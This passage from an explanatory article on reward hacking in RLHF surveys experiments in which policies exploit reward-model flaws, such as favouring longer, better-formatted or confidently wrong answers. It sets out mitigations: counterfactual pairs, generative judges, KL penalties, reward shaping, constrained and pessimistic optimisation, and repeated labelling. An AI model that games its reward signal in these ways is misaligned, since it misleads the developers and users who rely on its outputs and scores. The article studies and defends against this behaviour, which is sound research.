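|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
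| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

Another benchmark, RM-Bench, has a hard section in which the rejected responses are longer and better formatted than the preferred ones. The ordinary reward model was right on only 33.6% of these comparisons and GRM on 32.0%, both well below chance. Preserving the backbone's ability to write, as GRM does, evidently didn't stop the reward model from relying on style. On the same section, the correlation between score and length was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for BNRM, although BNRM wasn't specifically trained against length bias. Length accounted for about 24% of the variation in the ordinary model's scores and 1.5% in BNRM's.

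Duan and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using a larger BNRM. GPT-4.1 compared one policy's answers with those of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and preferred the policy's in 50% of cases and the original's in 22%. Two people with doctorates then compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. On average they preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of cases and the original's in 31%, though one evaluator's margin was narrower, at 52% to 42%.

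These are human judgements, which the experiments by Coste, Eisenstein and Yang lack. But the judges compared the trained policy with the model before PPO, not with a policy trained using an ordinary reward model, so the result shows that training helped but not how much of the benefit came from the new reward model.

The researchers compared policies trained with different reward models on eight standard benchmarks, and the BNRM policy had the highest average score. Most of its improvement over the original model came from two tests. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and from 66.5% to 83.3% on RACE, a reading test. PPO is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so part of the gain probably comes from a change in how the model presents its answers.

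### Training pairs that break false cues

Developers can also change the data so that a superficial cue no longer predicts the label. In a counterfactual pair, the responses differ in the quality that matters, while the cue is either the same in both or stronger in the worse one. For example, a concise answer about the wine stain might be preferred to a padded version with the same advice. An answer to the right question might be preferred to an equally polished answer to a different question. Tone and formatting don't distinguish the answers in the second pair, so the reward model has to use the prompt.

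*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes the Robust Reward Model (RRM) as constructing extra preference pairs that help to separate real preferences, which depend on the prompt, from artefacts that don't.

Removing pairs is less effective. When Singhal and colleagues balanced one dataset so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between score and length hardly fell. *ODIN* (2024) instead trains two reward-model heads, one to follow length and another to be uncorrelated with it, then uses only the second to train the policy.

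*AutoRule* (2025) gives some evidence on how length control affects policies. It compared several rewards for training a Llama 3 8B policy with GRPO. The policy's win rate against the supervised model began to decline after step 52 with the ordinary reward, with or without a length penalty. With a stricter form of length control, the win rate stayed high on prompts like those used in training, but not on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of instructions. Each check used 128 prompts, so chance could move a win rate by four or five percentage points.

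These methods can fail when the labels favour the cue. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM, InfoRM and RRM with preferences that favoured biased responses. Under PPO, the share of biased responses rose with all three. With WARM it reached 100%, and the policy's win rate passed 90%. InfoRM and RRM slowed the rise, but their policies reached win rates of only 64% and 70%. In best-of-n, the share of biased responses and the win rate rose together, almost identically for all three, because every reward model scored biased responses higher.

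The slower rise with InfoRM and RRM may therefore mean only that they gave the policy a weaker signal. If people choose the biased responses, a reward model cannot learn from those choices alone that the bias is a fault. Someone has to identify the cue and supply pairs in which the response containing it is rejected.

### Judging in words

A generative reward model keeps its word-predicting head and writes its judgement as text. It may first check the answer's claims or arithmetic, then give a verdict that software converts into a number. A scalar head produces its score from the hidden states of a single pass through the text, whereas a generative model can use its earlier conclusions in later steps. Developers can also read its reasons, though these may not reflect what determined the verdict.

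A rubric makes the criteria for judging responses explicit. Wang and colleagues built the rubric behind Multi-Head ProbeRM from 70 human preference pairs. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol saw which response people had preferred and proposed criteria that would explain the choice. A second language model then applied the criteria without seeing the label. If it didn't pick the preferred response, GPT-6.1 Sol revised the criteria, with up to ten attempts in total for each pair. The second model picked the preferred response for 68 of the 70 pairs within those attempts. The researchers then removed overlapping criteria and generalised the rest into 25, five for each dimension that ProbeRM scores.

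The check ensures that a rubric reproduces human choices, so it can preserve label errors. If labellers preferred copied sentences, a criterion that rewarded copying would pass. A person could read that criterion and delete it, which is an advantage over a scalar model.

Scoring responses through written judgements is slow, which matters because reinforcement learning may need millions of scores. Wang and colleagues scored four benchmarks in about 23 minutes with their four-billion-parameter ProbeRM, whose linear heads had already learned to predict rubric grades. AutoRubric, which applies rubrics through generated text, took 17.5 times as long, or more than six and a half hours.

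The developers of GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Nano say that policies exploit generative reward models less easily than scalar ones. Experiments give mixed support for this. *AutoRule* extracted explicit rules from a language model's written reasoning about preferences, then rewarded the policy for following them. The policy's win rate stayed high both on prompts like the training prompts and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where length control had failed. Automatic judges picked the winners, so the experiment doesn't show that people would agree.

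Raychev's story experiment is less encouraging, since the gold rating usually peaked lower with reasoning judges than with direct judges. But both kinds of judge were language models that answered in words, so the experiment doesn't compare generative models with scalar heads.

Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of reward hacking why having a model write out its judgement doesn't remove the problem. A language model used as a judge has its own blind spots and stylistic preferences, and a policy can learn to exploit them just as it can exploit a scalar score.

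## How far can limits on the policy or fresh labels reduce the problem?

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and limit how strongly they optimise the policy against its score. Alternatively, they can collect comparisons of the policy's newest responses and retrain the reward model on them. Limits are easy to apply but sacrifice some of the improvement training could have produced. Fresh labels can raise the best achievable quality, but people have to supply them.

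### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence from its starting point, the policy had about the same gold reward whether or not it was trained with the penalty. The penalty made gold reward level off sooner, which has the same effect as stopping training early.

At the same divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy reward than the unpenalised ones. This is expected in theory, because the exponentially tilted policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence. But their gold reward was no higher, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

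Even without a penalty, PPO's limit on each update slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This indirect effect seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and Gao's team couldn't explain why. Rane and colleagues point out that PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability too far in one update, but doesn't bound the total drift.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* later found a clearer benefit from a KL penalty. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered a Gemma 2 policy's proxy reward but improved its win rate. The paper compared policies after equal amounts of training, whereas Gao's team compared them at equal divergence. The two results are compatible because a penalty can help a run that would otherwise pass its peak, even if it doesn't raise the peak.

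Too strong a penalty also has a cost, because it holds the policy back from real improvements as well as from exploiting errors.

The same coefficient can also produce different amounts of drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target:

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

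While the divergence is at least 20% above its target, the penalty weight β grows by 2% per update, which doubles it in about 35 updates. The target was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive writing. This method controls how far the policy moves, but developers still have to find out what distance is safe.

### Stopping before quality falls

Developers can save checkpoints during training, have an independent judge compare the checkpoints' responses, and keep the best checkpoint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts, among other tests, because a high reward-model score isn't enough.

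A fixed number of training steps is a poor substitute for these checks. In the reward-shaping experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy began to decline after about 10,000 steps. The 9-billion-parameter version began to decline after about 1,500, and its win rate eventually fell to zero. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy showed no evident collapse.

The checks must also be large enough to tell checkpoints apart. The same study used 256 test prompts, so chance could move a win rate near 50% by about three percentage points. Choosing the checkpoint that scores best out of ten on such a test partly selects for luck. Collecting more judgements reduces this problem but costs more. Even then, stopping can't produce a better policy than the best one reached during the run.

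### Flattening high rewards

Another approach is to transform the score so that the policy gains little from pushing it very high, as in the method from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* described earlier. Its reward is

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward model's score for a reference response to the same prompt. Raising a response's score from level with the reference to one point above it increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising it from five points above to six increases the reward only from 0.993 to 0.998.

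The researchers tested this transformation against several others by training the smaller Gemma 2 policy with each for one epoch. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, compared the resulting answers with the supervised model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used for training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 50.0% | 899 |
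| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Logistic function of the score minus the reference | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed although it bounds the reward at any given moment. One possible reason is that the upper bound rises with the running mean, so the policy can keep raising its reward.

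The researchers attribute part of the transformation's benefit to its effect on PPO's value model. Very large rewards make the value model's predictions less reliable, which can lead to excessive policy updates. Consistent with this explanation, the transformation helped less with GRPO, which has no value model.

Two of the paper's authors also compared 200 pairs of answers from another experiment. They preferred the trained policy's answers to the reference answers in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. The similar rates support the judge's reliability, but they don't show that people prefer this transformation to the alternatives.

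The transformation had only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly helped by keeping the policy near its best for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. The reward also levelled off during this period, which developers can use as a signal to stop without repeated outside evaluations. One drawback is that an excellent answer receives hardly more reward than a good one. The transformation also preserves the order of the scores, so an overrated answer still ranks above a better one.

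For the same reason, flattening the scores has no effect on best-of-n. Developers can instead draw fewer responses. In the earlier wine-stain example, four draws give the highest average true value, and 16 draws do barely better than one. But a small n also reduces the improvement on prompts where the reward model is accurate.

The reward-shaping paper also cites a 2024 method by Jinnai and colleagues that regularises best-of-n using minimum Bayes risk, which favours responses similar to the other samples. This makes an unusual response less likely to be selected for its score alone, but it can also exclude an unusually good one.

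### Constraining each reward

When developers combine several rewards, such as one for relevance and another for fluency, each may stop tracking quality at a different level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that these levels depend strongly on how the component rewards are correlated. Testing each component separately may therefore give the wrong limits for the combination.

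Their method uses constrained reinforcement learning to keep each component within the range where it is useful. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. Typically, the multiplier grows while a component is above its limit, which reduces the policy's incentive to raise that component further. The other components can keep improving, which stopping the whole run would prevent.

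With only one reward model, a constraint can do much less. If the policy has to reach a target proxy reward while staying as close as possible to its starting point, the ideal solution is again the exponentially tilted policy. In the wine-stain example, average true value peaks when average proxy reward is about 0.56, so a target of 0.56 would bring the policy to that peak but wouldn't make the peak any higher.

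Developers also have to find the limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes doing this for a single reward model. The researchers trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted their proxy rewards against a gold model's scores. They repeated this several times and chose the most conservative threshold. This requires several extra training runs and a trusted judge, and a conservative threshold gives up improvement in runs that could safely have continued. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer an adaptive method that searches for the limits within one run, using gradient-free optimisation.

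### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

Pessimistic methods aim for a policy that performs acceptably even if the reward model is wrong. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds this caution into the reward model by training it to give low scores to responses found by rejection sampling, which draws several responses from an initial policy and selects among them by reward. The reward model must still predict the labelled preferences well, so the penalty should fall mainly on high scores that the labels don't support.

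Standard robust optimisation instead chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across all reward functions close to the learned one. This can be too cautious. Suppose the reward model scores the blotting answer 1.0 and the advice to wash as usual 0.6, and the true values could differ from these scores by up to 0.5 in total. In the worst case, the whole 0.5 comes off the answer that the policy gives most often. Robust optimisation therefore chooses a policy that gives each answer half the time, although blotting scores much higher.

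In May 2026, Wang and colleagues addressed this with their Wasserstein regret method, which minimises the worst regret instead. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy under the same true reward. If blotting is really worth only 0.5, a policy that always recommends it has a regret of just 0.1, because the alternative is worth 0.6.

In general, let r_i be the learned score of response i, π_i its probability under the policy, and δ the total possible error in the scores. The worst regret is

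δ + max_i(r_i − δπ_i) − Σ_i π_i r_i

In the example, the worst regret is lowest, at 0.09, when the policy recommends blotting 90% of the time. An even split has a worst regret of 0.45. The regret method therefore hedges against error while still using the learned ranking. As δ approaches zero, the policy chooses the highest-scoring response, and as δ grows, it moves towards giving every response the same probability.

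A language model has too many possible responses for this problem to be solved exactly, so the training method estimates the correction from sampled responses and adds it to the reward as a bonus. In experiments with a gold reward model, standard robust optimisation reached a gold reward of only 0.79 at its best, which supports the criticism that worst-case methods can be too cautious. PPO peaked at 1.20, GRPO at 1.27 and the regret method at 1.43.

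These are peak values, so they show how good a policy each method can reach, but not whether developers would know when to stop. Developers also have to choose how much error to allow for. Allowing for too little means the policy can still exploit the reward model, while allowing for too much gives up real improvement.

### Labels collected while the policy trains

All these methods rely on a reward model whose labels may not cover the responses the policy later writes. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting every label at the start of training. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. The early labels had taught the reward model only part of the task. They concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

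Their standard procedure requested labels less often as training went on, so that the reward model was useful from the start but could still adapt. The labels were cheap. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about 36 dollars, while the computing for each Atari run cost about 25 dollars. Judging a long answer, though, takes more time and often more expertise than choosing between two short video clips.

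With language models, the benefit depended on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained with online labels, collected throughout training, and offline labels, collected only on the original model's responses. For continuing text in a positive or descriptive style, 5,000 labels of either kind gave similar results. For summarisation, both methods used 60,000 labels, and labellers preferred the online policy's summaries in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts.)

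One explanation is that the style tasks needed little data, so the initial labels already covered what the reward model had to learn. The summarisation result is harder to interpret because the labellers favoured copied sentences, and the online policy may have won partly by learning that preference better.

Online collection also made the system harder to build and debug, because a fault in labelling, reward modelling or policy training could stop the whole process. By the time the team identified a careless labeller, that person's choices might already have influenced the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in batches. Developers would train a reward model, hold it fixed while training the policy, then label the new policy's responses and repeat. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this cycle effective but expensive and time-consuming.

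### How much repeated rounds should help

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model on fresh labels before each one. The prediction requires two assumptions:

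- α and β stay the same in every round;
- the distances covered in successive rounds add up to d.

Each round then adds

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward. Multiplying by k gives the total,

d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than a single round would give over the same total distance.

With the earlier illustrative values of α = 0.36 and β = 0.12, and d = 7.39, one round reaches a gold reward of 0.89. Two rounds reach 1.50 and four reach 2.12, so each doubling adds the same amount. Fresh labels don't change the α term, which Gao and colleagues associate partly with regressional Goodhart, so in this model the loss from regressional Goodhart remains however many rounds there are. They also expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short, because otherwise enough rounds would produce an unlimited gain.

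Assuming that α and β never change is also optimistic, because it implies that each new round can add as much gold reward as the first. Later rounds start from a better policy, which may leave less room for improvement.

### What happened over four rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplying the labels. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts.

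After one round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, the methods that restarted each policy from the supervised model kept gold reward positive at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

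The best method trained each new reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from the supervised model. Training on only the newest labels worked less well, but still much better than a single round. Each reward model in that version trained on no more labels than the first, so the improvement came from labelling more relevant responses, not just from having more data.

Combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging either their scores or their weights, wasn't clearly better than using only the newest one. With the larger proxies, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the best method by the fourth round.

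Continuing from the previous policy keeps the earlier training, but it can also keep the damage from over-optimisation. With this method, average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous policy and that policy's own starting point gave steadier gains on average, but runs that had badly over-optimised still did not recover.

The most reliable approach therefore requires new labels, a growing training set and a full policy run in every round. Its diminishing gains also fit poorly with Gao's assumption of constant coefficients. This isn't a direct test of the formula, because the distances from successive rounds can't be added together when the policy restarts.

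### Updating the reward model without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a January 2026 paper, introduces R2M, a method meant to keep the reward model up to date without relabelling. R2M collects the policy's hidden states for each response. A small attention module combines them with the reward model's final hidden state, and the scalar head scores the result. During training, the combined state is gradually given more weight relative to the original one.

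After each policy update, R2M trains the attention module and the head but leaves the reward model's backbone frozen. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It trains on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and an extra term that widens the differences between scores. This takes much less time and memory than retraining the whole reward model.

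The researchers tested R2M with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. For a Llama 3 policy with eight billion parameters, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% with ordinary RLOO to 34.5% with R2M. Updating only the head, without the policy's hidden states, gave 31.0%, and replacing those states with random noise gave 25.4%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, labelled by a language model, also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

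These results suggest that the policy's hidden states contain useful information about quality. R2M saves labelling work, but its training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so it doesn't provide the independent correction that a new human judgement can. If the reward model scores a confident wrong answer highest, that answer is labelled as preferred and the update can strengthen the error. R2M policies also moved further from their starting point, and win rates for the finished policies don't show at what distance quality would begin to fall.

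### Why the same labellers repeat the same errors

New labels from the same people can reduce reward-model error but leave label error in place. Lambert also asks how far developers should optimise for the judgements of hired labellers when other people will use the model.

Collecting fresh labels over several rounds can make a reward model learn labellers' errors more precisely. Suppose labellers prefer a convincing wrong answer to an honest expression of uncertainty 60% of the time. That preference rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. If the starting policy rarely writes such answers, the first dataset might include only ten relevant comparisons, and with ten labels the standard error is about 0.65. Once the policy writes these answers often, a later round might supply 1,000 comparisons, which reduces the standard error to about 0.06 and makes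 the reward model favour the wrong answer more reliably.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe a similar danger, that policies and evaluators can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. The experiments by Wolf's team can't detect this problem because the same gold model supplied the labels and measured the result.
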